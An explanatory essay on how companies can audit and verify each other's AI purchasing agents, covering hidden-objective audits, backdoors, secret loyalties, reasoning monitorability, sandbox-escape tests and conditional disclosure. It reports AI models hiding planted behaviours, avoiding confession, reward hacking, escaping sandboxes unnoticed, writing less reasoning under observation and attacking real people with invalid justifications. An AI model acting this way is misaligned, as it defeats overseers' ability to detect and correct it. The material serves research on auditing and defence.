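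The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. One group of models learned from 3,000 demonstration chats mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved this way. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them good evasive replies or by doing that and also penalising confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their summary that, without the training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of prompts and the demonstration-trained ones on about 9%. Penalising confessions reduced these figures to about 2% and 1%.

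An investigator agent, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

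| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, with its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

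The interpretability tools did worse than the best methods that need no access to the network's internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, five interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models penalised for confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false confessions.

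The investigator caused part of the shortfall. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, it never used text completion. In other runs it had the right evidence but failed to guess what the evidence meant. For one model that cheats by writing the expected test answers into its programs, the sparse autoencoder showed patterns about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles.

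User sampling, which means having the model write user messages, was the most useful tool for investigating the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. Many of the messages came from people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator tried claiming the same and saw that the model treated it differently. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while no interpretability tool helped. An agent that behaves well only towards its tester also changes its behavior depending on who the user is, so user sampling might reveal which testers the scooter maker had prepared for.

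Detection was harder when models were trained on demonstrations rather than documents, and when they were penalised for confessing. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models with neither of these features and 22.2% for models with both. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The headline figure of 58.0%, for text completion with the helper, averages success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% on the two document-trained groups with only about 31% on the demonstration-trained models. A principal with something to hide would presumably make its agent as hard to audit as it could.

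### What a clean audit is worth

Before the audit, the bicycle maker has some estimate *p* of the probability that the agent has a hidden objective. Let *d* be the probability that the audit detects such an objective, and *f* the probability of a false alarm on an honest agent. If the audit finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

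Suppose *p* = 10%, *d* = 58% and there are no false alarms. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 have a hidden objective. The audit catches 58 of them and passes the other 42, along with all 900 agents without one. The probability that an agent that passes has a hidden objective is therefore 42/942, or about 4.5%. The audit roughly halves the risk, and whether that is enough depends on how much the bicycle maker could lose.

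The probability falls only to 6.7% with the 35.5% detection rate of chat alone, and to 8.0% with the 22.2% average on the hardest models.

The assumption of no false alarms is generous. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the investigator always had to make ten guesses, so its success rate doesn't measure how well it recognises an honest agent. It would make ten guesses about an honest agent too, and somebody would have to check them. If those checks wrongly flagged 20% of honest agents, an agent that passed the audit would still have a 5.5% chance of having a hidden objective. An agent that was flagged would have only a 24% chance of having one, because the 58 true alarms would come with 180 false ones.

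The scooter maker can also test agents against the audit before submitting one. Suppose it trains five versions of a hoarding agent, runs the bicycle maker's audit on each in private, and submits one that passes. If each version has an independent 42% chance of passing, at least one will pass with probability 1 − 0.58⁵, or about 93%. A clean audit then leaves the probability that the submitted agent hoards at 9.4%, almost the same as before the audit. The bicycle maker can reduce this risk by keeping its tests secret and asking for a cryptographic commitment to the weights before the audit begins.

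An auditor could get a better result by using the models now available that are much stronger than Haiku 4.5, letting them work for longer, giving them several tools at once and showing them the training data. However, Sheshadri and colleagues say their models may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour arose more diffusely, because narrow training leaves clearer traces in the activations.

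The bicycle maker gains more from a second audit that uses a different method than from repeating the first. Two independent audits would reduce the 10% to 1.9%, but repeating the same audit helps less because repeated audits tend to miss the same things. With chat alone, the investigator found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but for one model with a bias against AI regulation, it succeeded in only 1 of 16. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14 of 16.

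### Secret loyalties and planted behaviour

FAI distinguishes three kinds of hidden objective a model can have: a systematic political bias; a backdoor, where a specific signal triggers a covert action; and a **secret loyalty**, which leads the model to advance a particular party's interests wherever it finds an opportunity.

Everyone expects the scooter maker's agent to be loyal to the scooter maker. A secret loyalty would be to somebody else, such as the company that trained the underlying model or a government with influence over that company. It could harm both buyers. If their agents use the same model, for instance, both agents might steer orders towards a supplier that the model's developer owns. The buyers then have a common interest in auditing the model, and could share the cost and the findings.

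Narrow loyalties are difficult to find by questioning alone. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments in which audits of this kind mostly missed them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours can't be found efficiently even with full access to the model.

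This theorem doesn't make every audit useless. For auditors with full access, Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for specific learning methods, which are much simpler than those behind language models, and left open whether it extends to other popular methods. The theorem also doesn't imply that hidden behaviours are usually undetectable, and Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator found many of the hidden behaviours in their study.

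The result also does not carry over to a model that two parties train together or under observation, because it concerns a dishonest trainer who works alone. In the full-access case, that trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues name three ways to prevent this: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several parties draw them jointly.

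The bicycle and scooter makers could draw them jointly as follows.

1. Each company picks a large random number in secret and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it.
2. Once both commitments are public, each company opens its own.
3. They add the two numbers, keep a fixed number of final digits, and use the result as the seed for training.

Neither company can choose its number after seeing the other's, so the seed is random if at least one company picked its number at random. A company that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal the number it committed to, so the rules should treat a refusal as cheating. Someone must also replay the training or check a proof of training to confirm that the training used this seed and followed the agreed procedure.

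Goldwasser and colleagues warn that checking is much harder when the trainer contributes expertise as well as computing power, because there may be no standard procedure to check against. Someone could also plant a behaviour through the training data, even if the random numbers are sound. The companies have some protection against this if both can read the data. Lamerton and Roger found that a language model could pick out planted training examples, though less precisely when the examples were rare. Joint training also can't rule out an aim that the model acquired by accident.

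A buyer that receives a finished model could try to disable a planted behaviour without finding it, either by training the model further or by adding random noise to its inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues find that some planted behaviours survive further training. They also find that adding noise can work, but only if the buyer knows roughly how much a trigger changes an input, and that too much noise makes the model useless.

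Being observed can also benefit the trainer. FAI argues that a developer whose models undergo regular independent audits can truthfully tell an official who wants a backdoor that auditors would find it. Like Schelling's messenger, the developer benefits from being visibly unable to comply. This works only to the extent that the audits can detect a backdoor.

### Whether written reasoning reveals intentions

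Many agents write out their reasoning, known as a **chain of thought**, before they act. If the scooter maker's agent writes "nobody will check, so I'll order double", the bicycle maker has strong evidence of a hidden aim. Innocent reasoning is weaker evidence that the agent has no hidden aim, because it may not have written down everything that affected its decision. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more.

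That advantage is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports the UK AISI's finding that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about 6 minutes. Deciding to order 800 controllers instead of 400 needs far less thought than either, so the hoarder could easily make that decision without writing anything down.

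Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this with explicit instructions and gave no figures for ordinary use. A counterparty still has reason to worry, because the scooter maker could put such an instruction in a secret system prompt. When OpenAI told its own agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning.

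The institute also tested a monitor that could see agents' actions but not their reasoning. The agents tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A double order needs only one step, but the bicycle maker can detect it if the supplier reports the quantity.

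Even a full and readable explanation may not give the real reason for an action. During a UK AISI security exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

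Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model writes that the situation isn't real. The bicycle maker should do the same, because an agent that hoards during a test and says it was only a test might give the same excuse for hoarding during a real order.

### Predicting what a change would do

Interpretability tools might reveal thoughts that an agent doesn't write down. Anthropic used such tools on its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and a judge model found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A counterparty needs to know whether the agent would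 have acted worse if it hadn't been aware of a test.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help with this kind of question. Its system looks for unexpected behaviour, changes one thing in the prompt, and compares 30 replies before and after. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's parameter names caused the error. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

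The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into questions about whether a given change would affect a given behaviour. A change counted as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted the answers, either from the transcript alone or with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions or those of predictors from OpenAI and Google.

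The tools' output usually mentioned both the altered detail and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. When altering the detail did affect the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. For the purchasing agent, such a tool's output might include "rival company" and "large order" without indicating whether the rival was the reason for the order.

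Despite these results, interpretability can still help auditors. All three tools have helped in earlier auditing games, where researchers had trained a specific quirk into the model, and AuditBench includes cases where they helped a great deal. They seem better at suggesting where to look than at predicting what an agent will do. Taylor (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and likewise reported that methods for examining a model's internals are promising but not yet mature enough to replace other kinds of oversight.

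A counterparty that can run the agent can make a change and observe the effect instead of predicting it. The bicycle maker could give the agent the same shortage 30 times with the rival's name and 30 times without it, then compare the orders. A complete investigation in Karvonen and colleagues' system, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2. These experiments give good evidence about causes that a tester can add or remove. The agent's suspicion that it is being tested is the hardest cause to remove, because a message saying that the order is real may look like part of the test.

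Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how changes would affect their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts. This could help a developer that wants its model to explain itself. The bicycle maker would have less reason to rely on the agent's predictions, since the scooter maker controls the training and could teach its agent to give reassuring ones.

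### Formal guarantees for small networks

A mathematical proof would avoid the problem of unfamiliar situations, because it can cover every input in a stated range. The simplest method follows the range of possible values through the network. If a neuron computes 2*x* − *y*, and both *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1, its value lies between −1 and 2. The verifier uses this range to work out the possible values in the next layer, and continues to the output.

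These ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. Suppose another neuron computes *y* − 2*x*, which lies between −2 and 1, and the next layer adds the two neurons. The sum is always zero, but a verifier that uses only the separate ranges can establish only that it lies between −3 and 3. Over dozens of layers, such errors can grow until the proof rules out almost no outputs. More precise methods track how the values depend on one another, but they need much more computation.

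Formal guarantees have so far covered small models. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracy levels for tiny one-layer networks, similar in design to language models, that pick out the largest of a few numbers. They used an understanding of the networks' internal workings to shorten the proofs. A purchasing agent built on a model with billions of weights is far larger than the networks in either example.

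A proof also needs an exact statement of the claim, and nobody has written a formula for "this agent aims to share scarce parts fairly". "This agent never orders more than 400 controllers" is exact, but it is a claim about behaviour, and a cap in the surrounding code establishes it with much less work.

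## Disclosing private information only on conditions

The bicycle maker can learn more from source code, test results and interpretability tools if the scooter maker reveals more of its agent. But the scooter maker may refuse, because the bicycle maker could use what it learns for other purposes. With **conditional disclosure**, a party reveals private information only to a counterparty whose agent is bound to use it as agreed.

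### How full disclosure can hurt the discloser

The simplest harm is theft. An inventor has to describe an idea before anyone will pay for it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors work out their longitude. After he showed it to the officials in charge of the longitude prize, they kept changing the conditions, and he waited forty years for his reward. Patents and non-disclosure agreements help only after an idea has been misused, and the inventor has to discover the misuse and prove it. The scooter maker faces the same problem with its agent's weights.

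A counterparty can also exploit an agent it can predict. Suppose the scooter maker's agent gives in to any threat of more than $50,000 in damage. A counterparty that can read this threshold will threaten $51,000 in damage, whereas one that has to guess may threaten too little or not try. If the agent is allowed to pay up to $90 per controller, a supplier that reads this limit can charge $90 even if it would have sold for $60.

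Code can also contain facts about its owner. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that once one party shares its source code, the other may be able to read private information from it without disclosing any of its own. For example, if the purchasing program orders extra parts before a factory closes for repairs, anyone who reads it learns when the factory will close.

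### Unraveling

Honest parties might reveal everything anyway, because a counterparty will suspect anyone who stays silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, called **unraveling**, in 1981. Suppose the quality of a seller's product is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. The seller can prove the number but can't fake it, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 5.5, so sellers with a quality of 6 or more would earn more by proving it. The average among the silent sellers would then be 3, so those with a quality of 4 or 5 would also prove theirs. This continues until only sellers with a quality of 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer that any silent seller has that quality.

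Titova and Zhang (2025) explain in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that the argument needs a seller that always gains from a better reputation and a buyer that can adjust its response in small steps. If the price is fixed and the buyer purchases whenever the expected quality is at least 5, all ten sellers can stay silent and still sell. Silence is also weak evidence if disclosure is expensive, or if the counterparty doesn't know whether the silent party could prove anything. A company may offer no attestation report simply because its hardware can't produce one.

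With AI agents, the main problem is that disclosure can reveal more than the party wants to prove. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where a party does worse when the other side knows everything, for instance because the other side then offers the least the party would accept. The scooter maker might have a fair agent and still hide its code to keep its price limit secret, so the bicycle maker can't conclude that the agent hoards just because its code is hidden.

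### A war that disclosure could prevent

DiGiovanni and Clifton show how harmful this can be with an example of two countries disputing territory. They use variables for the quantities, but suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner gets all the territory. Country 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only country 2 knows which it is.

| | Country 2 is strong | Country 2 is weak |
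|---|---|---|
| Country 2's chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Country 2's payoff from war | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Country 1's payoff from war | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Shares for country 2 that neither side would fight to avoid | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

A peaceful split exists whether country 2 is weak or strong, but no single split works for both. Country 1 makes one offer, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. If country 1 offers a share of 0.7, both types accept and country 1 keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, so country 1 gets 0.8 or 0.1, for an average of 0.45. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and war breaks out half the time.

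A strong country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also learn the location of a weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows that the weak point is in one of two places. Suppose that in a surprise attack on the right place, country 1 would gain 0.1 and country 2 would lose 0.3, while in an attack on the wrong place, country 1 would lose 0.2. Country 1 wouldn't attack without an inspection, because it would lose 0.05 on average, but it would attack after one. The strong country would then get an offer of 0.7 and lose 0.3 to the attack, leaving it with 0.4, which is less than the 0.7 it gets by staying silent and fighting.

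Now suppose country 1 negotiates through an agent that is bound never to use the location for an attack, and country 2 can verify this. Country 2 then lets the agent see everything. The agent offers 0.7 if country 2 is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and country 2 accepts in both cases. Country 1 gets 0.3 or 0.8, so restricting its own agent raises its expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.55.

Country 2 gets what it got before, so country 1 receives the whole benefit of avoiding war. Country 2 could demand some of that benefit by submitting an agent that, when country 2 is strong, discloses this only in return for 0.8. Country 1 would still get 0.5 on average. Both agreements are possible, and the theory doesn't determine which one the countries will reach.

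### The theorem and its proof

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise the example to any number of parties. Each party submits a device, such as an AI agent, whose actions and disclosures can depend on the others' devices. Their theorem uses three conditions on payoffs. A party's **type** is its private information, for instance "strong, with a weak point in the north".

- Payoffs are **feasible** if the parties could produce them by agreeing on what everyone does for each combination of types. The agreement may include a shared random draw.
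- Payoffs are **interim individually rational** if each type of each party gets at least as much as it could secure while the others punish it. "Interim" means that the party knows its own type but not the others'.
- Payoffs are **incentive compatible** if no party would gain by claiming to be a different type.

In symbols, a party of type *t* with payoff *x*(*t*) meets the second condition if

*x*(*t*) ≥ maxₐ E[*u*(*t*, *s*, *a*, τ(*s*))],

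where *a* is the party's own action, *s* stands for the others' types, τ is the punishment they have agreed on, *u* is the party's payoff, and E is the average over the types the others might have.

By the theorem, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. They don't have to be incentive compatible. This matters in the war example, where a weak country would claim to be strong if it could, to get 0.7 instead of 0.2. With verifiable disclosure, it can only show its true type or show nothing.

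To prove the theorem, DiGiovanni and Clifton construct a device for each party that follows two rules:

1. Disclose my type to each party that submitted its agreed device, and to nobody else.
2. If everyone submitted the agreed device, take the agreed action. Otherwise, punish the party that didn't.

If everyone uses these devices, all parties learn each other's types and can carry out an agreement that depends on them. If one party submits a different device, the others still share their types among themselves, which is enough to coordinate the punishment. The deviating party learns none of their types, so by the second condition it can't get more than the agreement would have given it. The devices therefore form an equilibrium. The rules avoid circular reasoning because they depend on which device a party submitted, so nobody has to work out what that device will do.

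In the war example, if country 1 submits an agent that would attack the weak point, country 2's agent discloses nothing and rejects every offer. Country 1 then has to fight both types and gets 0.35 on average, compared with 0.55 under the agreement.

Two earlier theorems show what conditional disclosure adds. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) considers parties who can make promises that depend on one another's promises but can't prove their types. Equilibrium payoffs must therefore also be incentive compatible, which rules out peaceful offers of 0.7 to the strong country and 0.2 to the weak one.

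*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) studies contracts that refer to each other's text. An earlier version (Peters and Szentes, 2009) illustrates the idea with American states that exempt one another's residents from income tax. A state that wants to exempt only residents of states with a reciprocal law has to define "reciprocal law" in terms of itself. Peters and Szentes solve this by giving every possible contract a code number, so that a contract can specify a response to each number.

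These contracts can reveal types, but according to DiGiovanni and Clifton they do so unconditionally. A party that later has to punish an opponent has already revealed its private information to that opponent. For example, Country 2's contract would reveal the weak point even to an attacker.

| | Can a party prove its type? | Who learns it? | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges | No | Nobody for certain | Feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible |
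| Peters and Szentes | Yes | Everyone, including a party that breaks the agreement | A smaller set than Forges' |
| DiGiovanni and Clifton | Yes | Only parties with the agreed device | Feasible and interim individually rational |

### A program that discloses on conditions

The devices in the proof have the same weakness as Tennenholtz's exact match, because even a harmless difference in a device triggers punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extended Oesterheld's simulation method to write a program that evaluates other programs by their behavior. Before acting, it simulates the other programs to check that they disclose their types and keep to the agreement. Before disclosing its own type to another party, it checks that that party discloses in return and acts as agreed.

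Each check can start further simulations, so the program needs a way to stop. At each level of simulation, a shared source draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below a small value ε, the programs at that level disclose without checking further and can also cooperate without a full check. Because all programs receive the same draw, they stop together even with more than two parties. They can't detect which level they are on, so a dishonest program can't behave well only in simulations.

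The shortcut makes the program slightly exploitable. On average, a party that submits a different program can gain at most

*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. With *u* = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is 5 × (1/0.9801 − 1), or about 0.10. The square appears because the program is sure to punish a cheat only if neither of the first two levels takes the shortcut, which has probability (1 − ε)², or about 98%.

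A smaller ε reduces the possible gain but makes the simulation longer. A full chain of checks ends when two successive levels draw numbers below ε, which takes about 10,000 levels on average when ε is 0.01. When ε is 0.05, it takes about 420 levels, but the possible gain rises to 0.54. The number of simulations also grows exponentially with depth unless the system stores and reuses its answers. The program is therefore more useful as evidence that conditional disclosure doesn't require identical code than as a design for two companies to use as it stands.

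### What a party must verify before it discloses

Country 2 can't take back the location of its weak point once it discloses it, so it has to verify country 1's agent first. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a party has to demonstrate that the code it shared governs its behaviour, and that no present AI system or human institution is as transparent as their theorem requires. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks will understand each other's promises unless their developers coordinate. The theorem also assumes that disclosed facts are true, so someone still has to check them by inspecting the army.

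In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object that companies may not want to reveal their agents' strategies or source code at all. In their alternative, each agent proposes only its own next action. If all agents accept the combined plan, the environment carries it out. Otherwise, each agent chooses freely. For the motor-controller order, the supplier could play the environment's role by holding both orders until both companies accept them. The companies would then need to trust only the supplier. But a proposal proves nothing about private facts, so the method wouldn't help a strong country show that it is strong.

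### Copies in a sealed environment

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They work out what the agents' devices would do and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. People can't do this, because a human inspector would remember what they had seen.

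The method still requires both parties to verify that the box has no other outlet and that each copy matches the agent acting outside. Even a permitted report can carry a secret. A price between $0.01 and $1,000 can take 100,000 values, enough to encode about 16 yes-or-no facts. In the war example, a one-word answer is enough, because country 1's copy could accept the deal if the weak point is in the north and refuse it if it is in the south. Country 1 would then know where to attack.

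Country 2's copy can prevent this only if it recognises such a rule in the other agent, which is hard if that agent is a large neural network. A safer design would have a short program calculate the offer from country 2's strength alone and output only that offer. The location then couldn't affect the output, so neither side would have to predict what a network would do with it.

### Secure multi-party computation

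**Secure multi-party computation** lets parties calculate a result from private inputs without showing the inputs to each other or to anyone else. Suppose the two companies want to know whether their combined needs exceed the supplier's stock of 1,000 controllers. They can use a method called garbled circuits:

1. They agree on the calculation and break it into small yes-or-no operations.
2. The bicycle maker encrypts the table of possible results for each operation, along with its own input.
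3. The scooter maker obtains the keys that match its input. A special protocol hides from the bicycle maker which keys these are.
4. The scooter maker works through the encrypted tables. Each result unlocks one entry in the next table, and the last one gives an encrypted answer.
5. The bicycle maker supplies the key to the answer, which is only "yes" or "no".

This method comes closest to meeting DiGiovanni and Clifton's requirement because the calculation itself is the binding device. Both companies know the calculation, stronger versions of the protocol let each detect whether the other departs from it, and neither has to trust a chip. However, the scooter maker could enter a false figure for its needs or ignore the result when it places its order. In this version, it also learns the result first and could refuse to pass it on.

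The calculation must also be small. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token to run a 7-billion-parameter language model under multi-party computation. At that rate, a 300-token message would take 25 hours. Multi-party computation therefore suits a twenty-line purchasing program much better than a negotiation between language models.

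A zero-knowledge proof could let a party prove one fact while hiding the rest, but the counterparty has to know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, expects a forklift, and gets an elephant. Proving that something is possible can also help a rival, even if the proof doesn't reveal how to do it.

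*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general zero-knowledge method exists for facts that depend on someone's judgement or on an experiment. For example, a company may want to prove that its secret molecule passes a laboratory test. To have the laboratory repeat the test, the verifier would have to submit the molecule, and would then know the secret.

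Chiesa and colleagues show that the laboratory can solve the problem by signing its results. The company can then prove it has a valid signed result without revealing the molecule. In the war example, a neutral inspector could sign a statement of country 2's strength, and country 2 could show country 1 only that statement. Country 1's agent would never learn the weak point, so nobody would need to bind it. But country 2 would have to trust the inspector with the secret, and country 1 would have to trust the inspector's judgement.

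### Agreements that release a secret or delete it

Stephenson and colleagues use trusted hardware to protect an inventor who negotiates with an investor. They call the arrangement NDAI, a combination of "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) and "AI".

1. The inventor gives its agent the secret, and the investor gives its agent a maximum budget.
2. Both agents run in an enclave that the two principals have checked.
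3. The inventor's agent shows the secret to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
5. If either refuses or time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. In an ordinary negotiation, the investor could take the idea after hearing it, so the inventor says nothing and earns $400,000. In the enclave, the inventor's agent can safely disclose everything. The agents split the extra $600,000 equally, which gives the inventor $700,000 and the investor $300,000.

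The agents don't have to be perfect, because the investor's budget limits how much its agent can overpay and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one calculation, where the most valuable invention is worth 1 and the inventor's normal share is 60%, the investor still gains on average until its agent's payment errors reach 0.6. Without the budget limit, the gain disappears when the errors reach 0.4.

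Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. They split the secret among several enclaves run by different providers, so that *k* providers must collude to steal it. If the owner detects each breach with probability *p* and a provider that is caught loses *C*, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

*k* · *C* · (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

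With three providers, a 50% chance of detecting each breach and a penalty of $1 million, the limit is $21 million. If the chance of detection is 1%, it falls to about $92,000. The recent physical attacks on enclaves make the lower figure more relevant when an owner can open its own server unobserved.

The enclave's main program can be very short because it only has to release the agreement or delete the session. Both parties can read it and use attestation to confirm that it is running. That meets much of DiGiovanni and Clifton's requirement if the chip is secure. But the program protects the secret only until the parties reach a deal. An investor that has paid for an invention may use it, whereas country 1 must not use the weak point even after a peaceful settlement. To prevent that use, the enclave would have to release the territorial split and delete the location whatever the outcome.

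Agents also have to recognise when disclosure is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent in 2,000 simulated conversations. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing the whole invention).

| What the inventor's agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
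| It is in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but they differed widely after a successful one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. On average, an unsupported claim had a much larger effect than the successful check that followed it. The enclave and its attestation results were fictional, and companies now have stronger models. Even so, a principal shouldn't let the model decide whether to disclose a secret. Ordinary code can check the signature and give the model the secret only if the check succeeds.

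### An AI inspector that reports only a verdict

An AI inspector can examine a confidential agent and tell the counterparty only whether the agent passed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that AI auditors can design new tests based on what they find and can have their memory wiped afterwards. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the parties agree on a model, its prompt, the inputs it may receive and the outputs it may give. The model keeps no record between sessions. For example, a regulator could ask whether a company stores passwords safely, and the model would read the company's code and answer only "yes" or "no".

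A one-word answer limits how much private information leaks, but it can still reveal something harmful. "Does this agent give in to threats above $50,000?" is a yes-or-no question, and ten such questions with different amounts are enough to find the agent's threshold among 1,024 possibilities. Both parties should approve each question and limit how many the inspector will answer.

Longer answers are harder to control. Duddu and He built a system in which a model inside an enclave answers questions about private documents, and tested it with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When attackers used prompts designed to extract sensitive details, the unprotected models repeated them word for word in 57 to 100% of their answers. The researchers then trained the models to resist these attacks and added another model to check and rewrite the answers. This reduced the rate to about 1%, or up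 to 3% when they counted paraphrases. However, the checker and the judge that looked for paraphrases were copies of the same model, so they may have missed the same leaks.

The checks added 8.6 seconds to answers that took about 2 to 3 seconds, and rewriting took another 29.4 seconds. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time.

The inspector can also be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues call its guarantees heuristic, because nobody can state exactly what a question in ordinary language requires. In an early test, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether colourings of random graphs were valid, and it was right only 35% of the time. Current models are much more capable, but ordinary code is still better for a check that can be defined so exactly. An AI inspector is more useful for questions that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as whether a purchasing agent treats its rivals fairly.

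Shumailov and colleagues also propose using a public model to inspect private code during attestation. This would help meet DiGiovanni and Clifton's requirement, because country 2 could learn whether country 1's agent is bound without either country revealing its secrets first. Both countries would still have to verify the enclave, the inspector and its prompt, but they could verify a public inspector once and reuse it in many deals.

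As with other audits, country 1 could revise its agent in private until the agent passes a public inspector's checks. The countries should therefore wait until country 1 has committed to its agent, then draw the inspector's questions at random from a large approved list.

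## How reliable a check must be to support a bargain

All the checks described so far can miss a dishonest agent, but an imperfect check can still support a bargain. It has to make the scooter maker lose on average by sending a dishonest agent, and leave the bicycle maker confident enough to deal with an agent that passes.

### When honesty pays

Suppose the scooter maker disguises a hoarding agent as one that follows the conditional rule. The bicycle maker's check catches it with probability *d*, and the bicycle agent then hoards too. The scooter maker gets *P* = 1 if the check catches its agent and *T* = 5 if it doesn't. An honest agent would get *R* = 3. Honesty therefore pays when

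*R* ≥ *dP* + (1 − *d*)*T*, which means *d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, so a check that catches half of all disguised hoarders is enough.

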